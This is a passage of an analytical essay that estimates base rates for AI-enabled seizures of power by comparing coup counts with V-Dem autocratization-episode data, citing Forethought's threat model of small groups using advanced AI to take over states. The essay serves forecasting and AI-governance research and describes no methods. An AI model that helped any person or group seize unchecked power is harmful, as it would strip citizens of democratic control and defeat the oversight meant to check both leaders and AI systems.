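# Autocratization episodes and coup counts as base rates for AI-enabled seizure of power

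## What do coup counts and autocratization episodes measure?

In an AI-enabled seizure of power, one person or a small group relies on advanced AI to take largely unchecked control of a state. None has happened yet, so anyone estimating the probability of one has to start from how often people have seized power without AI. Political scientists keep two kinds of record that could supply this base rate. One is a list of coups. The other tracks how democratic each country is each year and marks autocratization episodes, the periods when a country's score falls a long way. A forecaster who starts from the coup list will give a democracy a lower yearly risk than one who starts from autocratization episodes, and much of the gap comes from what researchers chose to count in each record.

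People who write about AI-enabled seizures of power draw on the history of both coups and autocratization. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI systems better than top human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking could let a tiny group take over even an established democracy. It identifies leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the most likely perpetrators. As historical background, it cites the about 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010 and the growing concern about leaders who remove the checks on their own power from inside the system. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies govern the systems they use internally, also distinguishes between the two, warning that someone could use these systems against an elected government gradually or by a coup.

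### Reference classes, base rates and hazards

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a starting probability, such as all countries since 1950 or rich democracies since 1950. The base rate is how often the event has occurred in that class. A hazard is the probability that the event happens in a given year in a case where it has not yet happened.

An invented example shows how these fit together. Suppose a researcher follows a group of democracies for 1,000 country-years in total (a country-year is one country over one year) and sees 20 of them collapse into autocracy. A country drops out of the count once it has collapsed. The hazard, *h*, is then 20 divided by 1,000, or 2% a year. The chance that a democracy gets through one year is 1 − *h*, and the chance that it gets through *n* years in a row is (1 − *h*)^*n*. The chance of a collapse at some point in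 those *n* years is whatever remains:

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

With an annual hazard of 2%, a democracy's chance of collapsing within ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. This is slightly less than ten times 2% because a democracy that collapses in year three cannot collapse again in year seven.

The formula assumes a constant yearly hazard. If AI makes a seizure easier over time, the forecaster needs a separate hazard for each year and has to multiply the yearly survival chances together, then subtract the product from 1: 1 − (1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂)…(1 − *h*ₙ). The hazard is also an average across the countries in the class. An average of 2% could mean that every country runs a 2% risk, or that half run a 4% risk and the other half almost none. For a forecast about one country, that difference can matter more than anything else in the calculation.

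### What counts as a coup

*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by "the military or other elites within the state apparatus" to unseat the sitting executive.

Powell and Thyne count an event as a coup attempt only if it targets the chief executive. In 1959 the Argentine military forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign, but this does not count because Frondizi stayed in office. The perpetrators have to come from within the state, though they need not be soldiers. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, made a failed attempt to take power in 1962 that counts, but the Tanzanian army's overthrow of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 does not, because the army was foreign. The attempt has to be illegal, which excludes a Thai general's blunt advice to his prime minister in 2008 to step down. It also has to be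 overt, though not violent. The Haitian government arrested eight senior police officers over an alleged plot in 2000, but the plot does not count because nobody had moved to take power. An attempt succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days, so the Soviet plotters who deposed Gorbachev for three days in 1991 failed.

Powell and Thyne checked 2,141 candidate events from 14 earlier lists against these rules and discarded roughly 800. They could find no evidence for 171 of the discarded events, another 167 involved no overt attempt, and 153 were rebel or insurgent fighting. Their final list for 1950 to 2010 has 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. They have kept the definition and still update the list, adding an attempt in Niger on August 29, 2026.

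Dividing the 457 coup attempts by the number of country-years doesn't give a democracy's risk of a coup attempt. The attempts took place in 94 states, an average of almost five each, and only 12 of the attempts were in Europe. A coup against a dictator also counts the same as a coup against an elected president. The 2005 coup in Mauritania is on the list because it unseated the executive, regardless of its effect on democracy. It led to elections in which the coup's leaders barred members of the military from running. To get a rate for democracies alone, a researcher has to match the coup list against a separate record of which countries were democracies at the time.

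### Power grabs by leaders already in office

An elected leader can undermine the democratic system that elected them without unseating anyone. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016) distinguishes two ways of doing this.

In a self-coup, or *autogolpe*, a freely elected leader suspends the constitution and concentrates power in one move, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992.

Executive aggrandizement is slower. An elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, through legal channels such as referendums, new constitutional assemblies, or courts and legislatures that the leader's supporters already control. Bermeo defines it by how each change is made, either through some kind of vote or by legal decree from a freely elected official, which lets the leader present the change as the will of the people. In Ecuador, 82% of voters backed President Rafael Correa's 2007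 proposal for a constitutional assembly. Correa then persuaded the assembly to send Congress into permanent recess and take over its lawmaking. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) uses the same term when elected leaders dismantle democracy by steadily centralizing power, and sees clear signs of this in the United States under Donald Trump's second presidency.

Aggrandizement does not have to end in autocracy. Bermeo expects gradual changes to a limited set of institutions to leave a country in an ambiguous state more often than they destroy its democracy. A separate term, gradual capture, is therefore useful for aggrandizement that ends democracy. Incumbent takeover is the broader term for any expansion of power by a sitting leader beyond earlier limits, whether sudden or slow.

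The term "executive coup" can mean different things in political science and in writing on AI. Bermeo uses it as another name for the sudden self-coup. In the podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025), Davidson used it for the slow process in which a head of state packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists. His best example was Venezuela, a healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. He agreed that this process was the same thing as a self-coup, but on Bermeo's definitions it is closer to aggrandizement. Davidson conceded that it is hard to identify the point at which such a coup has happened, which makes these coups hard to count.

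### V-Dem's scores and regime types

Autocratization is the broadest of these ideas. It means a substantial and sustained decline in democracy, by any method, and it can happen in a democracy or in a country that is already an autocracy. Hungary autocratized as it moved from democracy to autocracy. Bangladesh was already an autocracy when it fell into the most repressive category in 2025.

The main source of data on autocratization is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a research project based at the University of Gothenburg. More than 4,200 scholars and other country experts take part, according to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026). The dataset covers over 600 attributes of democracy in 202 countries and territories, and goes back to 1789.

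V-Dem condenses this material into indices that run from 0 to 1, two of which matter here. The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) measures the quality of elections and the freedoms that elections need, such as freedom of expression, a free press, and the right to form parties and associations. It follows the political scientist Robert Dahl's concept of polyarchy. The Liberal Democracy Index (LDI) combines the EDI with a second component that covers checks on the executive by the legislature and the courts, civil liberties, and the rule of law. The average country's LDI peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since fallen by about a tenth.

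The United States in 2025 shows why the choice of index matters. V-Dem's measure of the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third that year, while the scores for elections held steady. Legislative constraints count directly toward the LDI but not toward the EDI, which V-Dem's researchers use to identify episodes of autocratization, defined as runs of yearly declines that add up to a substantial drop. A leader who neutralizes the legislature and the courts but leaves elections and the press alone could therefore go quite far before researchers identified an episode. The American case differed because freedom of expression, which counts toward the EDI, also fell. Nord and colleagues class the country as autocratizing.

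V-Dem's data also sort countries into four regime types.

| Regime type | What it means | Countries, end of 2025 | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive; basic freedoms are absent | 35 | China, Saudi Arabia |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections take place, but they are not free and fair enough, or freedoms of expression and association are too weak | 57 | Hungary, India |
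| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with satisfactory suffrage and freedoms of expression and association | 56 | Brazil, United States |
| Liberal democracy | An electoral democracy that also has legislative and judicial constraints on the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law | 31 | Denmark, Japan |

The most important boundary for a forecast is between electoral democracy and electoral autocracy. V-Dem's researchers call a change from the first to the second a democratic breakdown. Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies and 92 autocracies, but 21 countries are so close to the boundary that measurement error could have put them on the wrong side. The true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95.

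A forecaster using these data also has to choose which events to count. Nord and colleagues find 44 countries autocratizing in 2025, but some of those were already autocracies when they began to decline, and some of the democracies may never break down. The start of a democracy's decline and its breakdown are different events with different hazards, much as attempted and successful coups are.

The two records also overlap, because a coup that wrecks a democracy can appear in both. Since 2000, V-Dem's data contain only six one-year falls in the LDI larger than the American fall of 2025. Military coups caused five of them, in Fiji, Burkina Faso, Myanmar and Thailand (twice), and a self-coup in Tunisia caused the sixth. Adding a coup rate to an autocratization rate would therefore count some events twice.

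### Attempts against the incumbent and attempts by the incumbent

The most important difference for the AI question is who seizes power. Powell and Thyne count only attempts to remove the person in charge. They discarded 52 self-coups from earlier lists because the leader was the one grabbing power. Khaled el-Azm, for example, became premier of Syria in 1962 through a lawful vote of confidence, then quickly dissolved parliament and ruled by decree. He is not in the coup data because he unseated nobody. Powell and Thyne describe the discarded events as errors only relative to their own definition, and they refer readers who want to study power grabs by executives to a different dataset, Polity IV.

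Powell and Thyne's definition covers only one of Forethought's three likely perpetrators, a general who uses AI to overthrow a president. It excludes a president who uses AI to escape the limits of the office, however illegal the method, because the president is already the sitting executive. It also excludes the head of a private AI company, because the perpetrators have to belong to the state. The coup count is therefore a natural base rate only for the general's case, which history suggests is the least threatening of the three to a stable democracy. As Davidson told Filan, mature democracies have held up well against military coups and noticeably less well against leaders who concentrate power from within.

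V-Dem's record has the opposite weakness. It captures a president's gains in power because a country's democracy score falls no matter who causes the decline, but the score doesn't show who was responsible. To use autocratization episodes as a base rate for takeovers by leaders, a forecaster first has to separate the declines that a sitting leader drove from those that began with a coup or a war.

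## How does the episodes dataset decide that a democracy is declining?

V-Dem's researchers identify declines by applying a fixed set of rules to each country's yearly EDI scores. *Episodes of regime transformation*, by Maerz, Edgell and colleagues, explains the rules and applies them to 1900 through 2019. The resulting dataset, ERT, covers movements toward democracy as well as away from it. V-Dem updates it every year, and Our World in Data's *Democratic change* (2026) charts a version that runs to 2025.

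### The trouble with counting breakdowns or yearly changes

Earlier statistical work on the collapse of democracies mostly used one of two measures. The simpler one labels each country as a democracy or an autocracy every year, and records a breakdown when the label changes from democracy to autocracy. Maerz and colleagues object that, until it collapses, a democracy that has been declining for years gets the same label as a stable one. If it recovers instead, its decline is never recorded, so researchers can't compare the declining democracies that recovered with the ones that didn't.

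The other measure is the change in a country's democracy score from one year to the next. It picks up small movements but treats changes of the same size as equivalent everywhere. Maerz and colleagues doubt that a change of 0.05 means the same thing for Denmark, which scored 0.90 in 2019, as for Saudi Arabia, which scored 0.02 and so could not fall that far. Yearly changes also split a long process into pieces. If a leader takes eight years to subdue the press, no single year's drop may stand out, and a researcher who tries to explain each drop separately will tend to attribute it to whatever else happened that year.

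An episode groups the steps of a decline together. A binary record of Turkey's recent decline would show only the breakdown of its democracy in 2014, but in ERT the decline starts in 2007. Even that may be late, since Maerz and colleagues cite evidence that the ruling party began intimidating journalists soon after it won power in 2002.

### How the rules find an episode

An autocratization episode starts with a fall in the EDI of at least 0.01 in one year. It enters the dataset only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10. It continues until one of these things happens:

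- The score rises by 0.03 or more in a single year.
- The score rises by a total of 0.10 or more over five years.
- Five years go by without another yearly fall of at least 0.01.

The episode's final year is the last one with a fall of at least 0.01 before that point.

*Episodes of Regime Transformation Dataset (v2.0) Codebook* (Edgell, Maerz and colleagues, 2020) uses five years because that is the typical length of an electoral cycle. It includes the two rules about rising scores so that a decline does not overlap with the recovery after it. In the data available in 2020, the second of those rules never took effect, because a one-year rise of 0.03 always ended the episode first.

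The invented scores below take one country through the rules over ten years.

| Year | EDI | Change | Total fall since year 2 | Status under the rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | n/a | n/a | No decline |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.00 | No decline |
| 3 | 0.78 | −0.02 | 0.02 | Possible episode |
| 4 | 0.77 | −0.01 | 0.03 | Possible episode |
| 5 | 0.78 | +0.01 | 0.02 | Possible episode; the rise is too small to end it |
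| 6 | 0.74 | −0.04 | 0.06 | Possible episode |
| 7 | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.08 | Possible episode |
| 8 | 0.69 | −0.03 | 0.11 | Confirmed episode, starting in year 3 |
| 9 | 0.67 | −0.02 | 0.13 | Episode continues |
| 10 | 0.71 | +0.04 | 0.09 | Episode over; its final year was year 9 |

The fall in year 3 is big enough to open a possible episode, though it could easily be noise in the scores. In year 8 the total fall passes 0.10, which confirms the episode. Its start date is year 3, when the fall began. The rise of 0.04 in year 10 closes the episode.

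At the end of year 7, the dataset would have shown no episode, although the country was already in the fifth year of its decline. If the rise of 0.04 had come in year 8, the dataset would never have recorded the earlier loss of 0.08.

The lag can be longer than that in practice. V-Dem's researchers first identified Croatia's current decline in the data for 2025, yet they date its first fall to 2013. (Nord and colleagues give 2012 as the start because they use the last year before the fall as a baseline.) Cambodia joined the list at the same time, after a decade of small yearly falls added up. Some of these delays may come from revised scores, since V-Dem recalculates past years with every release, but the 0.10 rule would produce delays even if the scores never changed. Recent years therefore tend to look better at first than they do later. The count of autocratizing countries for 2021 has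 risen since V-Dem first published it, and Nord and colleagues warn that their count of 44 for 2025 could rise too.

How elections are scored adds another delay. V-Dem's experts rate the conduct of elections only in years when a country holds one, and the index carries those ratings forward until the next vote. If a leader spends the years between elections preparing to rig the next one, the election ratings will not change until that election takes place.

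Maerz and colleagues chose the thresholds of 0.01 and 0.10 by checking the resulting episodes against what happened in individual countries, not by deriving them from theory. They wanted to catch meaningful change as early as possible without letting episodes overlap. Nord and colleagues add that measurement error alone could produce a total change smaller than 0.10. The V-Dem Institute's *get_eps*, a guide to the function that searches for episodes, still listed the original thresholds as defaults in June 2025, and the 2026 release made only small adjustments to the method. Anyone can rerun the search with other thresholds using the free software in the V-Dem Institute's *Episodes of Regime Transformation (ERT)*. Lowering the 0.10 threshold would add many shallow declines, which would probably reduce the share of episodes that end in breakdown.

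### How an episode gets its outcome

The dataset uses V-Dem's four regime types, rather than the EDI, to decide whether a democracy broke down. A democracy that becomes a closed autocracy counts as having broken down immediately. One that becomes an electoral autocracy counts only if it then holds a national election as an autocracy or remains one for five years. This condition keeps a dip below the democratic threshold for a year or two, perhaps caused only by noise in the scores, from counting as a breakdown.

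The table gives the possible outcomes for a democracy in decline, with the number of episodes that Maerz and colleagues found for each.

| Outcome | What happened | Episodes, 1900–2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democratic breakdown | The country became a closed autocracy, or became an electoral autocracy and met the further condition | 65 |
| Preempted breakdown | The country became an electoral autocracy but returned to democracy before meeting the condition | 5 |
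| Diminished democracy | The country stayed a democracy but settled at a lower level for five years | 0 |
| Averted regression | The country stayed a democracy and either recovered or never stopped being a liberal democracy | 14 |
| Censored | The data stop before the outcome is known | 12 |

The five preempted breakdowns are Finland (1937–1940), India (1971–1976), Mali (1997–1998), North Macedonia (2000) and Georgia (2006–2010). Eleven of the 12 censored episodes were still under way in 2019, including those in India and the United States. The twelfth, Austria's, began in 1931 and breaks off in 1938 because V-Dem has no scores for the country under German occupation.

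The count of zero for diminished democracy is surprising, because the category sounds like the ambiguous state that Bermeo expected to be more common than outright breakdown. The dataset's rules explain at least part of the mismatch. A democracy whose EDI falls by less than 0.10 never enters the dataset, and damage confined to the courts and the legislature doesn't lower the EDI. Edgell and colleagues' codebook also counts any liberal democracy that declines but remains liberal as a case of averted regression, even if it never recovers. Partial declines are therefore probably more common than the count of zero suggests.

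### What happened to declining democracies from 1900 to 2019

Maerz and colleagues found 680 episodes. In 427 of them a country became more democratic, and in the other 253 it autocratized. Of those 253 episodes, 157 took place in countries that were already autocracies and 96 began in democracies.

The outcome is known for 84 of those 96. Democracy broke down in 65 of them, or 77%, and survived in 19. In 51 of the 65 breakdowns, the country then became even more autocratic within the same episode. By contrast, among autocracies that began to liberalize and whose outcome is known, only 39% became democracies.

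The 77% is too high to use as the chance that a democracy will collapse once it starts to decline. Every country in the calculation had already lost at least 0.10 on the EDI, and some had probably become autocracies by the time they passed that mark. In year 4 of the invented example, the country had lost only 0.03, so the 77% did not yet apply to it. An estimate for a country at that stage has to include all the small declines that stopped early, which ERT leaves out.

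The 65 breakdowns include coups as well as gradual captures. Maerz and colleagues matched their episodes since 1946 against lists of coups, including Powell and Thyne's, and found that more than a third of the episodes that ended in breakdown included at least one coup or coup attempt, typically toward the end. Turkey's democracy broke down through a military coup in 1980, and again in 2014 after years of decline under an elected government. Labeling each breakdown as the work of either a leader or the army isn't enough, because the coups tend to come late and a general can finish a decline that an elected leader started.

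Maerz and colleagues also report no successful coup in any episode that democracy survived, and conclude that military intervention almost never rescues a failing democracy. The finding follows partly from the definitions, since a successful coup against an elected government will usually itself count as a breakdown.

Other datasets give a different list of breakdowns. Maerz and colleagues compared ERT with a widely used binary dataset by the political scientists Carles Boix, Michael Miller and Sebastian Rosato. Only 26 of the 65 ERT breakdown episodes contain a breakdown in the binary data. Another 35 breakdowns in the binary data fall within episodes that began when V-Dem already classified the country as an autocracy. Polity, an older democracy index, records a breakdown in 30 of the 65 episodes. Differences in the years covered can explain some of this, and Maerz and colleagues take the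 comparison as a sign that their dataset captures cases the others miss. The comparison also shows that the datasets often disagree about which countries were democracies to begin with. This disagreement affects a base rate by changing both the number of breakdowns and the number of democracies that could have broken down.

### Why the figure for 2025 is lower

Nord and colleagues apply the same method to the declines under way at the end of 2025. Of the 44 countries then autocratizing, 28 were democracies when their episodes began. Democracy has since broken down in 15 of the 28, or 54%. The 13 that remain democracies include Argentina, Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States.

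The 54% includes countries whose declines aren't over, so the fall from 77% doesn't show that democracies have become better at surviving a decline. Eight of the 13 surviving democracies have been on the list for no more than two years, and some of the 13 may yet break down. Because the other 15 have already broken down, the share of these 28 countries that broke down can only stay at 54% or rise, unless V-Dem revises its scores.

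Leaving out the eight recently identified declines in which democracy has survived gives 15 breakdowns out of 20, or 75%, which is almost the historical figure. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the calculation still includes any recently identified declines in which democracy has broken down.

A country leaves the list once its decline stops, whether or not its democracy survived. South Korea left in the latest report, after its democracy withstood the president's attempt to impose martial law in 2024. Russia and Turkey left because they had become stable autocracies. Hungary has been an autocracy since 2018 but was still on the list at the end of 2025, because the episode that began in 2010 had not ended. A list of declines in progress will therefore always contain a disproportionate number of long ones. That could push the share of breakdowns up or down, depending on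 whether declines that end in breakdown last longer than the rest.

Borderline cases also make the number of breakdowns somewhat uncertain. Mexico, Indonesia and Moldova are among the 21 countries that V-Dem may have put on the wrong side of the boundary. It counts the first two as breakdowns and still classes Moldova as a democracy. Depending on how these three are classified, the number of breakdowns could be from 13 to 16, or 46% to 57% of the 28.

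Unfinished cases also distort the historical figure, though less severely. Under Edgell and colleagues' rules, an episode counts as a breakdown as soon as the country meets the conditions, even if its score is still falling. It can count as a survival only after the decline has ended. Among the declines still under way when the data stopped in 2019, breakdowns could therefore be counted before survivals, which pushes the 77% up. The share of breakdowns would range from 68% (65 out of 96) if democracy survived in all 12 censored episodes to 80% if it broke down in all of them.

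Even if it were perfectly accurate, the 77% figure would describe only countries already in decline. *How democracies prevail* (Boese-Schlosser, Edgell and colleagues, 2021) divides democratic resilience into two stages, first avoiding a decline and then surviving one, and the 77% covers only the second. To estimate the yearly risk for a democracy that is not declining, a forecaster also needs to know how often declines begin and how long they take to end in breakdown.

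## How much higher is the yearly risk in episode data than in coup data?

Since the Cold War ended, a democracy that was not already declining has had about a 2.7% chance each year of starting to decline. About 1.5% of all democracies have broken down each year, and about 0.6% have lost their government to a coup. The yearly risk in episode data is therefore about four and a half times the coup rate if a forecaster counts onsets of decline, or two and a half times if they count breakdowns. Much of that gap comes from counting different things. There may have been no gap during the Cold War.

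### Onsets and breakdowns since 1993

A fair comparison needs the same denominator for both rates, and the natural choice is the democracy-year (one democracy over one year). The rates in this table follow from the counts that Boese-Schlosser and colleagues give for the episode data.

| | 1900–1992 | 1993–2019 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Democracy-years at risk of onset | 2,186 | 2,188 |
| Onsets | 37 | 59 |
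| Onset hazard | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Democracy-years in decline | 153 | 298 |
| All democracy-years | 2,302 | 2,427 |
| Breakdowns | 29 | 36 |
| Breakdown hazard, all democracies | 1.3% | 1.5% |
| Breakdown hazard, declining democracies | 19% | 12% |

A democracy is at risk of starting an episode in any year when it is not already in one. From 1993 to 2019 there were 2,188 such country-years, and an episode began in 59 of them, which gives the 2.7%.

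The denominator for the breakdown rate should also include years of decline, because most democracies that break down have already been declining for a while. Democracies spent 2,129 years stable and 298 in decline, a total of 2,427 democracy-years, or about 90 democracies in an average year. Dividing the 36 breakdowns by 2,427 gives a rate of 1.5% a year.

That average hides a big difference between countries. Democracies spent about one year in eight in decline, and in those years their risk of breakdown was about 12%. In the other seven it was zero by definition, since the dataset records a breakdown only as the outcome of an episode. (The article's text gives 516 years in decline since 1900 where its table gives 451. The higher figure would cut the risk for declining democracies by about an eighth and barely change the other rates.)

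Another way to reach a breakdown rate is to multiply the onset hazard by the share of declines that end in breakdown. Of the 47 declines since 1993 with a known outcome, 36 ended that way, or 77%:

2.7% × 77% = 2.1%

This is higher than 1.5% mainly because of the 12 declines whose outcome was still unknown in 2019. The multiplication applies the 77% breakdown rate to them too, which adds about nine breakdowns that had not happened. The product would be 1.6% if democracy survived in all 12 and 2.2% if it broke down in all 12.

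The two figures also measure different risks. The 1.5% is the chance that a randomly chosen democracy, declining or not, breaks down this year, while the 2.1% is the chance that a stable democracy starts a decline this year that eventually ends in breakdown, possibly many years later. Completed declines since 1993 lasted 4.6 years on average, counting only the years before any breakdown. For a country that looks stable today, 2.1% is a better starting point, but a forecaster who uses it as the chance of breakdown next year will expect the breakdown too early.

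Newer data barely change these rates. A 2025 policy brief from V-Dem counts 64 onsets in democracies from 1994 to 2023 and 41 breakdowns. It gives no total for democracy-years, but if the number of democracies stayed near its 1993–2019 average, the onset hazard was 2.6% and the breakdown hazard 1.5%. The share of completed declines that ended in breakdown rose to 84%. Revisions to the data probably explain part of that rise, because the brief covers more years than the older data but counts only eight survivals instead of 11.

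### Why the list of declining countries gives a much higher number

According to V-Dem, 13 of the world's 87 democracies (15%) were in decline at the end of 2025. This headline figure is a prevalence, the share of democracies in decline at one moment. The yearly risk depends on incidence, the number of new declines each year, so reading the prevalence as a yearly risk can make the risk look far too high.

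The yearly rate of new declines and the share of democracies in decline are linked by how long declines last. From 1993 to 2019, about 2.4% of democracies began a new decline each year, and each decline took up about five democracy-years. Multiplying the two gives 12%, which matches the share of time that democracies spent in decline. A forecaster who reads the 15% as a yearly risk counts the same decline again every year until it ends.

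The number of countries newly added to the list is closer to an incidence. Nord and colleagues identified ten new autocratizing countries in 2025. The nonprofit Democracy Without Borders names them, and at least six were democracies: Croatia, Italy, Slovakia, Slovenia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six out of 87 is 7%, well over twice the historical onset hazard. But a country can join the list long after its decline began, as Croatia did, so the true onset hazard for 2025 will only become clear in later releases.

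Figures from older reports are even harder to compare, because they are based on a smaller drop on a different index. According to *Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020), V-Dem's annual reports at the time used a simpler test, a fall of at least 0.05 on the LDI over ten years.

### How often coups have succeeded against democracies

The raw coup list would make the yearly risk of a coup attempt look higher than that of an autocratization episode. Powell and Thyne count 457 attempts, which is 5% per country per year, given about 150 independent countries in an average year. That is higher than even the yearly risk of an episode starting in a democracy, but most of the attempts were against autocracies.

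The supplemental material for Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) lists successful coups from 1946 to 2014 in democracies, meaning countries that scored at least 6 on Polity IV, an index that runs from −10 to 10. Most of the entries come from a coup dataset by Monty and Donna Marshall, with additions from Powell and Thyne. The list has 35 coups, the earliest in 1958.

Twelve of the 35 successful coups against democracies took place between 1993 and 2014, from Gambia and Lesotho in 1994 to Thailand in 2014. At 90 democracies a year, those 22 years contain about 1,980 democracy-years, so the rate is 0.6% a year. If there were no such coups from 2015 to 2019, the rate for 1993 to 2019 would be 0.5%. These rates are approximate because the 90 is V-Dem's count of democracies, while the 12 depends on which countries Polity counts as democracies.

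The coup estimate also rests on only 12 events. If coups occur independently and at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 0.3% to 1.1%. The same calculation for the 36 breakdowns gives 1.0% to 2.1%. Breakdowns were probably more common than successful coups, but the ratio could easily be well above or below two and a half. The real uncertainty is larger than these ranges, because coups tend to recur in the same places. Fiji and Thailand account for four of the 12.

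There is no equally good list of failed attempts against democracies, but we can estimate a rough ceiling on the total number of attempts. About half of the attempts in Powell and Thyne's data succeeded. If the same was true in democracies, there were about 24 attempts from 1993 to 2014, or 1.2% a year. The true figure may be lower. *Coup d'État and Democracy*, an article in *Comparative Political Studies*, finds that attempts against democracies are much more likely to succeed, because limits on executive power make it harder for a leader to repress rivals. A higher success rate means fewer failures for each success. Powell and Thyne also announced on their data page in August 2026 that substantial revisions to their list were on the way.

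Coup attempts are arguably the fairest match for episode onsets, since both mark the start of something that may fail. If the 1.2% is about right, the onset hazard is a little over twice the rate of coup attempts.

### How much of the gap comes from counting

The size of the gap depends heavily on which events the episode data includes. The next table narrows those events step by step, and its last row gives the coup rate for comparison.

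| Event | Number | Yearly rate | Compared with successful coups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Onset of a decline | 59 | 2.7% | 4.5 times |
| Breakdown from any cause | 36 | 1.5% | 2.4 times |
| Breakdown without a successful coup | 24 to 31 | 1.0% to 1.3% | 1.6 to 2.1 times |
| Breakdown after a decline of three years or more | About 18 | About 0.7% | 1.2 times |
| Successful coup (1993–2014) | 12 | 0.6% | n/a |

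The largest drop comes from counting breakdowns instead of onsets, because a country can start to decline and still remain a democracy, while every coup on Bermeo's list removed a government.

The next step is to remove coups from the breakdowns, because the same event can appear in both datasets. Mali's democracy had lasted two decades when soldiers seized power in March 2012. Boese-Schlosser and colleagues treat that year as a failure at both stages of resilience, so one coup counts as an onset, a breakdown and an entry on the coup list. In their statistical models, democracies that experience coups are more likely both to enter an episode and to break down once in one.

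If all 12 coups Bermeo counts since 1993 were also breakdowns in V-Dem's data, subtracting them from the 36 would leave 24. But some may not match a V-Dem breakdown, because V-Dem may already have classed the country as an autocracy. At least five do match: the Mali coup and those in Lesotho (1994), Niger (1996), Fiji (2000) and Thailand (2006). That leaves between 24 and 31 breakdowns without a successful coup, or 1.0% to 1.3% a year.

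Counting each breakdown or coup once gives 36 to 43 events, or 1.5% to 1.8% a year. Adding the two rates would give 2.1%, because it would count the overlapping events twice.

Not all of the remaining breakdowns were gradual. Williamson, Akor and Edgell needed to screen out sudden collapses because *Democracy in Trouble* studies executive aggrandizement. Their version of the episodes data runs to 2022 and contains 65 breakdowns, 37 of which ended episodes lasting less than three years. Nine of these 37 episodes began with a coup. In another 11, the legislature or the schedule for electing the executive broke down, which Williamson and colleagues treat as a sign of a self-coup or another open power grab.

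Eighteen of the 37 short episodes began between 1993 and 2019. Subtracting them from the 36 breakdowns leaves about 18 that followed a longer decline, which gives a rate of roughly 0.7% a year. The subtraction mixes two versions of the dataset, so the exact number is uncertain, but the later V-Dem figures point to a similar rate of about 0.8%.

On this strict definition, slow breakdown has been only slightly more common than a successful coup. But the definition is probably too strict for forecasting breakdowns driven by elected leaders. It leaves out Benin, where democracy broke down in 2018 and 2019 under an elected president, Patrice Talon, and it leaves out self-coups, which are sudden but are still takeovers by a sitting leader. A reasonable range for breakdowns driven by elected leaders is 0.7% to 1.3% a year, though the top of that range includes some collapses that no leader planned.

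### Was the gap there during the Cold War?

The coup rate was much higher during the Cold War. Bermeo's table lists 22 coups against democracies between 1958 and 1989, and none from 1946 to 1957. Boese-Schlosser and colleagues count 2,302 democracy-years for 1900–1992 but give no separate figure for the Cold War. Its total cannot exceed 2,302, so the coup rate was at least 1.0% a year. If between half and three-quarters of those democracy-years fell between 1946 and 1989, the rate was 1.3% to 1.9%.

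The breakdown hazard for 1900–1992 was 1.3%. This includes breakdowns that Williamson and colleagues list in Belgium in 1914 and in Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Norway in 1940, when Germany invaded them. Without those five, the hazard falls to 1.0%. Coups against democracies in the Cold War were therefore about as common as breakdowns of all kinds, and possibly more common.

At least 11 of the 29 breakdowns before 1993 date from before 1946, which leaves at most 18 from 1946 to 1992, fewer than the 22 coups. If both sources agreed on which countries were democracies and every coup ended one, there would be at least as many breakdowns as coups. Some of the mismatch probably comes from countries such as Laos in 1960 and Somalia in 1969, which Polity rated highly enough to count but V-Dem may not have. In other cases the sources disagree about what a coup did. Bermeo lists the 1971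 Turkish coup, which the generals carried out by memorandum, but Williamson and colleagues record it as a decline that Turkish democracy survived.

These problems make the exact Cold War ratio unreliable, but the ratio has fairly clearly risen since then. Between the two periods in V-Dem's data, the breakdown hazard rose only from 1.3% to 1.5%, while the rate of successful coups fell from at least 1.0% to about 0.6%. Today's gap therefore opened largely because coups became rarer. *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans, 2014) also describes a pronounced decline in coups after 1991, and finds that international pressure pushed more of the remaining coup leaders to hold elections.

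Marinov and Goemans nevertheless called the coup the most important single cause of democratic downfall, both historically and when they wrote. With 12 coups against 36 breakdowns since 1993, that could be true of the recent period only if the other breakdowns are split among several causes. The claim is hard to defend if gradual takeovers and self-coups count as one cause, the elected leader.

The onset hazard rose from 1.7% to 2.7%, a larger rise than in the breakdown hazard. The raw counts rose much more. Boese-Schlosser and colleagues report about 0.4 new declines a year before 1993 and almost 2.3 a year since, more than a fivefold increase. Most of that increase reflects the larger number of democracies, because more of them will start to decline each year even if the risk to each stays the same. According to Boese and colleagues' earlier paper, 41% of countries were democracies in 1993,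 compared with 19% at the start of the previous wave of autocratization.

Declining democracies have also become less likely to collapse in any given year. Their yearly risk fell from 19% to 12%, but the share of democracy-years spent in decline nearly doubled, from 7% to 12%. The overall breakdown hazard is the product of the two:

1900–1992: 6.6% × 19.0% = 1.3%

1993–2019: 12.3% × 12.1% = 1.5%

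The earlier period's wartime invasions exaggerate the contrast, because an invasion can end a democracy in its first year of decline.

Researchers still disagree about whether the recent yearly risk of an episode starting is unusual. *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) argues that the rate of backsliding is within the historical range and that the economic characteristics of today's democracies explain it well. It also estimates an extremely low risk of breakdown for the United States, which is a reason not to apply any of these worldwide averages to a rich, old democracy.

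### Other counts of power grabs by leaders

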